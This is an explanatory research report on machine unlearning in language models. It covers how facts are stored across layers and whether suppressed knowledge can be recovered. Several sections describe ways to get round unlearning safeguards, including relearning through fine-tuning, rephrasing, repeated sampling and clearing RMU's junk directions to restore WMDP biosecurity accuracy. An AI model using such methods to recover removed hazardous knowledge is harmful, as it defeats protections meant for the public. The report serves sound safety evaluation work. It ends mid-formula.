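# Can unlearning edits to part of a language model keep knowledge from being recovered by other routes?

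## What is unlearning, and what would count as recovering the knowledge?

Machine unlearning is a set of methods for changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. This report covers large language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The alternative to unlearning, deleting the unwanted documents and training again from the beginning, costs far too much to do on request. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mentions several things a developer might be asked to remove, including copyrighted novels, assistance with biological weapons, and private details such as social security numbers. It also cites the European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA, privacy laws that give people a right to have their data deleted.

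An unlearned model may stop giving an answer even though its weights still encode the fact. This is a particular concern with the many methods that change only a few layers, because the rest of the network stays the same and may provide another route to the answer.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-2-7B, a model that many unlearning experiments use). The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream twice and adds something to it twice. Leaving out some rescaling, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps like this:

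$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between positions. If a question ends a few words after a person's name, attention at the last word can retrieve information from the stream at the name. The MLP layer ("multilayer perceptron", also called the feed-forward network) processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. One can read this as a memory in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies a fixed vector for each one detected. Much factual knowledge appears to be stored in these layers.

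After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token. Each part only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the attention and MLP parts. Editing one layer directly changes what that layer adds. It also changes what later layers add, because they now read a different stream, but what earlier layers added is still there.

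Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the vectors that the model computes while it processes a particular text. A fact is stored in the weights and appears in the activations when a prompt elicits it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, changes the weights. The training program computes a loss, which is higher the less probability the model assigns to the desired answer, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Most unlearning methods also fine-tune the model, but with a different goal.

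### A model that never saw the data

The forget set is the data whose knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge it should keep. The usual ideal is a reference model retrained on the retain set alone, and Zhang and colleagues define unlearning as making the edited model behave like this reference. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) lists four practical requirements: the model's answers on the forget set should differ greatly from its original answers, the effect should carry over to paraphrased questions, the model should keep its other abilities, and the procedure should take less computation than retraining.

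For most real data, the reference is too expensive to build. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by using fictitious authors. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 such authors, then fine-tuned existing models on them. Fine-tuning raised the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Building the reference takes little compute because it needs only a second fine-tuning run that leaves those authors out.

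TOFU's main score compares the edited model with that reference. For each forgotten question, the tester computes a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct one, adjusted for length. For example, one question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is the same sentence with "Romance" in its place. A model that knows the fact has a low ratio. A statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) then compares the distribution of ratios in the two models, and its p-value is called the "forget quality". A value near 1 means the test finds no difference between the models, and a value below about 0.05 means they are clearly distinguishable. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*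 (2026) applies the benchmark to a series of deletion requests and computes the score over all of them together, so the method scores worse if knowledge deleted earlier resurfaces.

The reference model wasn't trained on the forgotten authors, but its answers about them still partly match the true ones. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an overlap of 0.39 when 10 authors were forgotten, compared with 0.96 for the model trained on all the authors. Some of the reference model's overlap comes from shared phrasing and some from guessing. A right answer from an unlearned model therefore proves little until we know how often the reference model also gets it right.

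### The usual training objectives

Gradient ascent is ordinary fine-tuning in reverse: it raises the loss on the forget set, making the true answers less and less probable. Nothing tells it when to stop. Zhang and colleagues show that the push on an answer the model has already lost stays about as strong as before, so the weights keep drifting until the model produces gibberish. Gradient difference adds a counterweight. With $L$ for the average loss, it minimizes

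$$-L(\text{forget set}) + L(\text{retain set})$$

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, puts a floor under the forgetting term. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, let $\pi_\theta$ be the probability that the model under edit gives to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ the probability from before the edit. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

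where $\beta$ is a setting. As the answer becomes much less probable than it was, the loss flattens towards zero and the push fades. Fan and colleagues found that this comparison with the original model spreads the effort badly. On TOFU, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.81 on the half of the questions with the longest answers but only 0.58 on the half with the shortest. Their SimNPO drops the original model from the formula and divides by the answer's length $|y|$ in tokens, which (with an optional margin set to zero, as they usually set it) gives

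$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)$$

The drawback, according to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), is that no term in this loss keeps the model near its starting point, and general ability can fall sharply even with a retain term.

In practice researchers usually pair NPO and SimNPO with a retain-set loss too. Fan and colleagues compared the methods on the task of forgetting 10 TOFU authors:

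| Model | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on all authors | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.001 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.001 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The utility column makes the later methods look somewhat better than they are, because it combines nine measurements, and several of those, on real authors and general facts, barely changed. On the fictitious authors that the model should have remembered, the wording overlap fell from 0.98 to 0.54 under SimNPO.

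Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know", or work on activations instead of answers. RMU, for example, pushes the model's internal vectors towards random targets when the text concerns the forbidden subject. But the four objectives above are all calculated from the probability of particular answers to particular questions, and none refers to where the knowledge is. A model that has lost the fact can therefore reach the same loss as one that keeps it but no longer outputs it. Forget quality also compares output probabilities, so SimNPO's 0.99 could come from either kind of model.

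### Other test beds

Some TOFU answers, such as genres and birthplaces, can be guessed, which makes its results harder to interpret. *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduces PISTOL, which avoids this problem by using invented sales and employment contracts full of random strings that a model could not plausibly guess, such as the name Jkeq Cyfz or the address 442 Rcvvyy Boulevard. The answers are short and exact. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) uses a sample of 20 contracts with 20 questions on each. The same parties appear in several contracts, as they would in real records, and this makes forgetting harder. After unlearning with gradient difference on Llama-2-7B, answers about a contract between two highly connected companies still had an overlap of 0.65 with the correct answers, compared with 0.28 for a contract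 with a less connected partner.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text to test whether a model can forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books while keeping other articles or a fan encyclopedia about the series. It checks whether the model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether it leaks privacy by showing signs that the text was ever in the training data. A method can fail the privacy check by suppressing the text too strongly. If the model assigns the deleted text a much lower probability than comparable text it never saw, the difference is a sign that the text was in the training data. Only one of the eight methods tested avoided severe leakage.

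For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions test knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or a precursor to it. Each has four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but they don't treat a high score as proof that it is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the pieces. Models learn the knowledge WMDP tests during their original training, from an unknown number of documents, which makes WMDP closer to the real problem than TOFU. However, a true reference model would require a whole new pretraining run, and without one it is hard to say what a model would score after perfect unlearning.

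### Gone, suppressed or taught again

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the author Carmen Montenegro, and the model now says she writes romance. If the knowledge has been removed, the weights no longer link her name to historical fiction. Rewording the question does not recover the link, and anything her name produces in the activations would also appear in the reference model. After brief training on other forgotten authors, the model still gets facts about her right only by luck.

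Under suppression, the link is still in the weights, but something keeps it from affecting the output. The model gives the same wrong answer to the usual question. However, a differently worded question may produce "historical fiction", or the genre may be readable from the middle layers. The strongest evidence would be if brief training on other authors brought her genre back, even though no training example mentioned her. That training could not have supplied the fact, so the model must already have had it.

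Suppose the tester retrains the model on a handful of the deleted questions, including the one about Montenegro's genre, and the model then answers that question correctly. It would do so whether the fact had been erased or only suppressed, because the retraining included the answer. Leaving out only the genre question may not be enough. Maini and colleagues varied the invented book titles by using keywords from real books of each genre, so a model that relearns Montenegro's titles could work out her genre from them.

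One remedy is to give the reference model the same training. The unlearned model's recovery is then evidence of leftover knowledge only if it learns Montenegro's genre much sooner than the reference model does. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use this control to judge how reliable various unlearning scores are. They train both models for one pass over the forget set and compare how far a score moves in each. They need the comparison because the forget set contains the answers they test.

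Real cases can fall between suppression and true forgetting. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) includes a middle grade, "representation-level attenuation", for knowledge that has become weaker inside the model without disappearing. It defines true forgetting as equivalence to a retrained model, and none of the methods it reviewed achieved this. A well-controlled recovery shows that the knowledge was there, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it was gone, because a more persistent tester might recover it. Maini and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in some settings no audit can establish unlearning, even with a record of the entire training run.

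### What a tester can reach

A tester who sees only the model's answers can ask questions and rephrase them, as any chatbot user can. TOFU's truth ratio needs slightly more access, because it depends on the probabilities the model assigns to sentences that the tester picks. A tester with access to activations can read the residual stream at each layer or swap in vectors from another model. A tester with the weights can do all of this and also retrain, compress or prune the model.

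Security researchers distinguish black-box, gray-box and white-box access. Shankar and colleagues class relearning on small datasets as gray-box, where the attacker knows the model family or knows that unlearning took place but lacks full access. Relearning changes the model's weights, but an attacker can do it without having them, because some companies sell fine-tuning through an interface. For this case, Li and colleagues proposed that the provider run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before the model goes into service.

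How much protection suppression gives depends on who has the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run any test on a private copy for as long as they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In that case, only removing the knowledge gives lasting protection. A provider that keeps its model behind an interface can limit what users do and watch for repeated attempts, so suppression gives some protection, though a persistent user may still get past it with text prompts alone. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the full model to approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

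It is harder to say which kind of unlearning privacy duties require. Shankar and colleagues judge that suppression is enough against someone trying to make a model recite copyrighted text, that personal data calls for at least attenuation, and that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting. These judgments are about likely attackers and don't settle what a deletion law requires. A person who asks a company to erase a medical record may get a model that never mentions the record again but still has it in its weights. Even if the model has lost the contents, an abnormal reaction to the text can reveal that the record was once there. This matters because, as Lee, Huang and colleagues explain, knowing that someone was in a disease dataset can be enough to link them to the disease.

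## Where is a fact stored, and how many routes lead to it?

An edit to a few layers can remove a fact only if those layers hold it and no other part of the model does. Research on this question mostly uses short prompts such as "Joe Montana plays the sport of". Joe Montana is the subject, playing a sport is the relation, and football is the attribute the model should supply. Researchers interfere with some part of the computation and measure how the answer changes.

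### From a name to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced about 1,200 such prompts through each of two models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). The prompts came from CounterFact, a widely used collection of simple facts, and the model completed all of them correctly. The model predicts the next word at the last position in the prompt, so the researchers blocked that position from reading earlier ones, over a window of several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking it from reading the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking it from reading the other words lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the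 subject.

By that point, the stream at the subject's position holds much more than the subject's name. Geva and colleagues converted it into a ranking of the vocabulary, using the matrix the model applies after its final layer. For Joe Montana in GPT-J, the top of the ranking included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Across subjects, they measured the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In GPT-2, this share rose from about 4% for the average of the name's starting vectors to nearly 50% in the later layers. Most of this increase came from the early MLP layers. When the researchers set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that position, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

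The model still has to pick out the requested attribute. At least one attention layer did this for 68% of the prompts, and at least one MLP layer did for 31%. In the attention cases, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the stream at the subject's position, but first in what the attention layer added at the last position.

These two stages are fact lookup and attribute extraction. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) located the lookup stage in three newer models (Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B) using probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the activations at one layer. They counted as lookup layers those where the probe's accuracy rises steeply. Earlier research on Pythia-2.8B also found a preliminary step that combines the tokens of a name. This step is needed because "Joe" and "Montana" separately belong to many people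 and places.

The roles of MLP layers and attention overlap, because some attention heads also store facts. Each attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights. In about 30% of GPT-2's extraction events, and 39% of GPT-J's, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers. The percentages are estimates, because the researchers applied each head to plain token vectors instead of the enriched ones it normally receives. An edit that changes only MLP layers leaves any such links in place.

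### The MLP layer as a memory

The key-value reading of an MLP layer comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

where $x$ is the stream at one position and $f$ is the nonlinear function. The keys $k_i$ come from the first weight matrix and the value vectors $v_i$ from the second. The coefficient $m_i$ depends on how well the input matches the key, so it is different for every input, while the value vectors are fixed.

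To see what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 passages that gave each key its highest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns in each key's passages and found at least one for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to sentences that break off partway through a range of times.

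A value vector affects the answer through the logits, the scores the model gives all tokens before converting them into probabilities. If $e_w$ is the vector for token $w$ in the final matrix, one key-value pair adds $m_i(e_w\cdot v_i)$ to that token's logit, ignoring rescaling and effects on later layers. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, listed the tokens that each value vector favours most. One vector in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". Annotators could connect 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors, so much of what these vectors do has no obvious meaning.

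A fact usually shares its key-value pairs with other facts. In the 16-layer model, a typical input gave a nonzero coefficient to between 10 and 50% of the 4,096 pairs in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single value vector. Deleting one pair would therefore remove a small part of many facts.

The formula also shows that an edit can change what the layer adds either by rewriting the value vectors or by changing only their coefficients. Changing coefficients can have large effects. Geva and colleagues raised the coefficients of only ten value vectors and cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. According to *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), unlearning by fine-tuning seems to work mostly by changing coefficients, which would leave the stored content largely intact.

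The key-value reading is still an incomplete account of trained models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as one interpretation of the layer. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built MLPs that store chosen facts as key-value mappings, but they still describe the mechanisms of fact storage in language models as unclear. Their construction proves that an MLP can store facts this way, but not that ordinary training produces the same arrangement.

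### Several contributions to one answer

Because the stream is a running sum and the step from stream to logits is close to linear, one can calculate how much each attention head or MLP layer adds directly to the logit of "football". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, did this for Pythia-2.8B on a small hand-written set of facts, and also split each head's contribution according to the words it came from. They found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

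| Component | Main source of its contribution | Tokens it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The name | Particular facts about this subject, whatever the question |
| Relation heads | The words "plays the sport of" | Many sports, whoever the subject is |
| Mixed heads | Both | The right sport most of all, along with other sports |
| MLP layers | Probably the relation | Many sports, with no preference for the right one |

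Subject heads are active even when their attribute is irrelevant to the prompt. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised the logit of "basketball". A question about something else can therefore partly retrieve a fact. A tester who checks only whether the model's top answer to the original question has changed will miss this leakage.

The relation heads and the MLP layers at the last position contribute a lot to the answer, but they aren't routes to the fact, because they make sports in general more likely answers. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance did not fall on average. A model that had never been trained on text about Joe Montana could have the same heads, and it would answer with a sport, sometimes the right one.

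Adding up contributions from several parts of a network doesn't guarantee redundancy either. A spare route exists only if the parts left after a deletion are still enough to produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises multiples of 6. One part adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5, so the total is positive only for multiples of 6. If either part is deleted, the total is never positive and the network fails.

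The extraction counts in Geva and colleagues' 2023 experiments are better evidence of spare routes. On average, the final answer was the top token in the output of 2.15 attention layers per prompt. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject, the answer was still the top token in at least one layer's output for 30% of the prompts. In some of these cases, the relation alone may have made the answer easy to guess. In others, earlier layers may have copied information about the subject to the words after the name, where the last position could still access it. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot rule out this copying, and Chughtai and colleagues saw signs of it in their mixed heads.

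A route to a fact can also work in only one direction. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this happens because the model looks up facts at A's position and an attention head then extracts B, a process that doesn't lead from B back to A. If they are right, a model that learned both directions may have stored them separately. Unlearning that stops a model from giving an invented author's genre when asked about the author could then leave it able to name the author when asked about the genre.

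### Different neurons, the same fact

A neuron in an MLP layer is one key-value pair, and its activity is the coefficient. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that can stand in for one another. They first scored each neuron by how much its activity contributes to the probability of the right answer, and called the high scorers the fact's "knowledge neurons". Suppose that switching off neurons 1 and 2 barely changes this probability, and switching off neurons 3, 4 and 5 barely changes it either, but switching off all five makes it collapse. The researchers call such neurons degenerate, a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. Each group may also take part in other facts, so the two are not exact copies, and deleting one can damage knowledge that should stay.

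Checking every combination of neurons would take too long, so Chen and colleagues tested only pairs. They found degenerate pairs in two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT, and also in BERT and GPT-2. The pairs in BERT and GPT-2 ruled out the explanation that a model stores the same fact once for each language.

A follow-up paper, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), allowed groups of any size and formed them from strongly connected neurons. In GPT-2, switching off some of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, and switching off all of them lowered it by 55.6%. For facts with four groups, the drops were 12% and 92%.

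These numbers support redundancy but are weak evidence of how common it is, because the method kept only groups that could produce the fact on their own. In the same comparison, switching off both neurons in the pairs from the 2023 method lowered the probability by just 0.9% in GPT-2. Removing every group the new method found still left 44% of the original probability on average. Either other parts of the network also supported the answer, or the search missed some knowledge neurons.

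The 2023 experiments also indicate that a question in another language can take a partly different route. To change a fact in English or Chinese, Chen and colleagues edited either all the knowledge neurons found for that fact in the other language or only those found in both. They scored each method by how much more it affected the intended fact than an unrelated one. On the Chinese data in m-GPT, editing only the shared neurons scored 8.9, while editing all the neurons found through English scored 2.4. On the English data, the corresponding scores were 2.5 and 2.4.

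### When later layers compensate

Ablating a component removes its contribution while the model runs. If the answer barely changes, the component may have been unimportant, or later layers may have made up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how the rest of the network responds when one layer is ablated. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn by replacing its output at the last position with its output on a different prompt (a form of activation patching), and repeated this with 15 such prompts. For each layer, they compared its direct effect, which is what it adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with how much that logit dropped when the layer was ablated. The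 two would be equal if nothing later in the network responded.

In the middle layers the actual drop was much smaller, because changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from other attention layers. In the example prompts, attention layer 20 added more to the answer's logit after an earlier attention layer was ablated. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit but lowered it less once the answer had less support. Compensation was most predictable when attention layer 23 was ablated, with the size of that layer's direct effect accounting for 92% of the variation. Nearly all of that compensation came from the late MLP layers. Past layer 13, compensation was on average smaller than the loss, so ablation still lowered the answer's logit.

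The model developed backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that encourages them by switching off random parts of the network during training. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would have a similar effect.

The 70% figure for the Hydra effect applies to the last position, where extraction takes place. Early layers had almost no direct effect on the logits, although ablating them did great damage. Comparing a layer's direct effect with the actual drop after ablation is therefore a poor test of whether anything repairs a damaged lookup, and the Hydra effect is weak evidence either way for an edit to the early MLP layers.

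Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. For the Pythia models and the smaller GPT-2 models they used a million tokens of The Pile, a large public training set, and they used less text for others such as Llama-7B. They define

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

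If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda looked mainly at the 2% of tokens where each head has its largest direct effect, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, across model families and sizes. It made up for only part of the loss on average, and was very noisy. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the loss on another, making the right token more likely after the ablation than before.

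Some of this repair involves no backup component. Before the final matrix, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies what is left, including other components' support for the right token. On average, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda regard that figure as only a rough guide.

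Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, then ablating the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts, so an editor could not simply find and delete them too.

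Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain the rest by suggesting that each layer may correct whatever error remains in the stream's current prediction. Several heads could then do the same job, with a later one doing it when an earlier one had not. In support of this, they found heads that contribute less when their own output is fed back into their input, as if the job were already done. But the network doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads with basic functions, such as copying information from the previous token. Ablation also puts the network into states that no real text would produce, and some of the apparent repair may be an artifact of that.

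Self-repair matters less for unlearning than one might expect from the numbers. Gradient ascent and NPO compute their loss from the final output, after any self-repair, so if a later layer restores a forbidden answer, the loss reflects this and training continues to suppress the answer. Self-repair is a greater threat to edits that only delete a component, and to questions that the training never covered. It also makes ablation an unreliable guide to where a fact is stored, which is a separate issue from whether tracing methods find the best place to edit.

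### A worked example

Suppose that two routes lead to "football", that one adds 3 to its logit and the other adds 2, and that the only rival, "baseball", has a logit of 3. The probability of the right answer is

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+e^{3}}\approx 0.88$$

Deleting the stronger route leaves "football" with a score of 2 against 3 for "baseball". The probability of "football" drops to 0.27, and "baseball" becomes the model's top answer. A tester who checks only the most probable answer would conclude that the edit had worked. But if the tester draws ten independent samples, the chance that at least one is "football" is $1-0.73^{10}$, or about 0.96.

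The table adds three other cases. In one, later layers restore 70% of the deleted 3, a proportion borrowed from McGrath and colleagues for illustration. In another, both routes are gone. In the last, both routes are intact, but the edit has added a new signal of −6 against "football".

| State of the model | Logit of "football" | Probability of "football" | Chance that ten samples include it |
|---|---|---|---|
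| Before the edit | 5 | 0.88 | above 0.99 |
| Stronger route deleted | 2 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Stronger route deleted, 70% repaired | 4.1 | 0.75 | above 0.99 |
| Both routes deleted | 0 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Both routes intact, opposing signal added | −1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

With both routes gone, the model still outputs "football" at least once in ten samples 38% of the time, because it picks between two sports by chance. Results from repeated sampling therefore need to be compared with the retrained reference model's, just as single answers do. With an opposing signal, the model outputs the right sport less often than a model that never learned it, even though nothing has been removed. Anything that weakens that signal, such as rewording the question or a little training, would make both routes work again at once.

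### Routes that exist and routes that training builds

All the redundancy described so far is already in the model's weights. A tester can look for it without changing them, by asking in different ways, sampling more often or ablating components. Further training can also create a new route, so a model with no spare routes may still recover a fact.

How easily fine-tuning restores a fact should depend on which stage the edit damaged. Lookup is specific to each subject, whereas extraction is partly shared, since the same head can read out the sport of many athletes. If an edit breaks the heads that extract sports, but the early MLP layers still write "football" into the stream at Joe Montana's name, no working route remains. But fine-tuning on other athletes could teach some head to extract sports again, and that head would work for Montana too, even if no training example mentions him. If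 the edit had erased the lookup instead, the new head would have nothing about him to extract. Guo and colleagues give a similar reason for aiming their edits at the lookup layers. They expect that someone could find another way to extract whatever remains in the stream.

When an answer returns after training, checking which weights changed may not show whether the recovered route is old or new. In their 2024 experiments, Chen and colleagues taught models new facts and found that the weights that changed most overlapped heavily with the degenerate neurons. The models could also learn the new facts when those were the only MLP neurons free to change. A new route may therefore run through the same neurons as an old one, and training can be set up to avoid an edited layer.

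## What do edits to a few layers change inside the model?

Depending on the method, an edit to a few layers may only stop the rest of the network from using knowledge the model still holds, or it may erase an essential part of a fact stored in those layers.

### RMU: noise at one layer

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues proposed together with the WMDP questions. Its loss doesn't involve answers at all. It depends on the residual stream just after one chosen layer. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the stream there at token $t$ in the model under edit, and $h_{\text{orig}}(t)$ the same vector in an untouched copy. Averaged over the tokens of each text, the loss, as *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) sets it out, is

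$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_{\text{orig}}(t)\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is a random vector of length 1, $c$ sets the size of the target, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the stream towards the same random target whenever the text concerns the forbidden subject. The second discourages changes to the stream on all other text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that makes the target's size proportional to the length of the original activations. LUNAR, another single-layer method, replaces the random target with activations typical of questions the model cannot answer.

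The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested this with a method closely related to RMU on Zephyr-7B, a chat model. With one fixed vector, accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to chance. With a new vector at every step, unlearning failed because successive updates pushed in different directions and cancelled each other out.

Developers choose the layer used to compute the loss separately from the layers that training updates. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that the gradient flows back from the loss layer to whichever earlier layers the developer has selected. RMU usually updates three neighbouring layers. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) tried several sets of three on Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, and chose layers 5, 6 and 7.

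If training brought the first term to zero, the stream would equal $c\,u$ at every token of a forbidden text. The later layers would then receive no information about the text, and the model could not answer questions about it. But the weights of those layers would not change, so a fact stored in layer 12 would remain there, without the input that normally elicits it. RMU can therefore remove knowledge only from the few layers it updates, however well the training goes.

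### Clearing the noise

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, examined the unlearned Zephyr model released by Li and colleagues. On prompts about the forbidden subjects, the model's activations resembled the original model's up to the start of layer 8, where RMU had applied its loss. There they suddenly changed direction and grew much longer, and the model produced gibberish. The note attributes this to the edited layers adding a large "junk" vector to the residual stream.

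Such a vector can greatly shrink the rest of the stream, because the model rescales the whole stream before each layer processes it. If the vector is ten times as long as the rest and points in an unrelated direction, the rest shrinks to about a tenth of its usual size. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, RMU is very sensitive to keywords, and once a keyword triggers it, the distortion affects every later token in the prompt.

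If the junk merely hides the knowledge, removing it should bring the knowledge back. The researchers estimated one junk direction for biosecurity and one for cybersecurity from the average difference between the two models' activations on a handful of prompts. They stopped the RMU model from writing along either direction. Its text became mostly coherent again, and its activations returned to nearly normal lengths. On WMDP, the model regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biosecurity and about 45% on cybersecurity. Gandikota and colleagues measured biosecurity scores of 64.4% for Zephyr and 30.5% for the RMU version, so a 71% recovery would be a score of about 55%.

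This is good evidence of suppression. Two directions averaged over a few prompts could not have supplied the answers to hundreds of other questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the RMU model's weights. But this procedure does not help someone who wants the knowledge, because estimating the directions required the original model, which already answers the questions.

The part that didn't return is harder to interpret. RMU's implementation changes only the MLP output matrices, so the researchers suggested that neurons which used to respond to the forbidden subjects now write junk instead. That would be real removal, because the neurons' old contributions would be gone. A preliminary check was inconclusive. Clearing two directions may also have left other distortions, which could hide knowledge the model still has. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives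 another reason to expect other tests to recover more. It reports that RMU shifts activations largely along their principal directions, those in which they vary most, and that changes there are easy to reverse.

### ELM: the predictions of a novice

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, also edits a few early layers, but it trains them towards a particular set of predictions instead of a random vector. The original model supplies the target. It processes each forbidden text once with an introduction that attributes the text to an expert on the subject, and once with an introduction that attributes it to a novice. The target probability of the next token $x$, given the text so far, is

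$$P_{\text{target}}(x)\propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x\mid\text{novice})}{P(x\mid\text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

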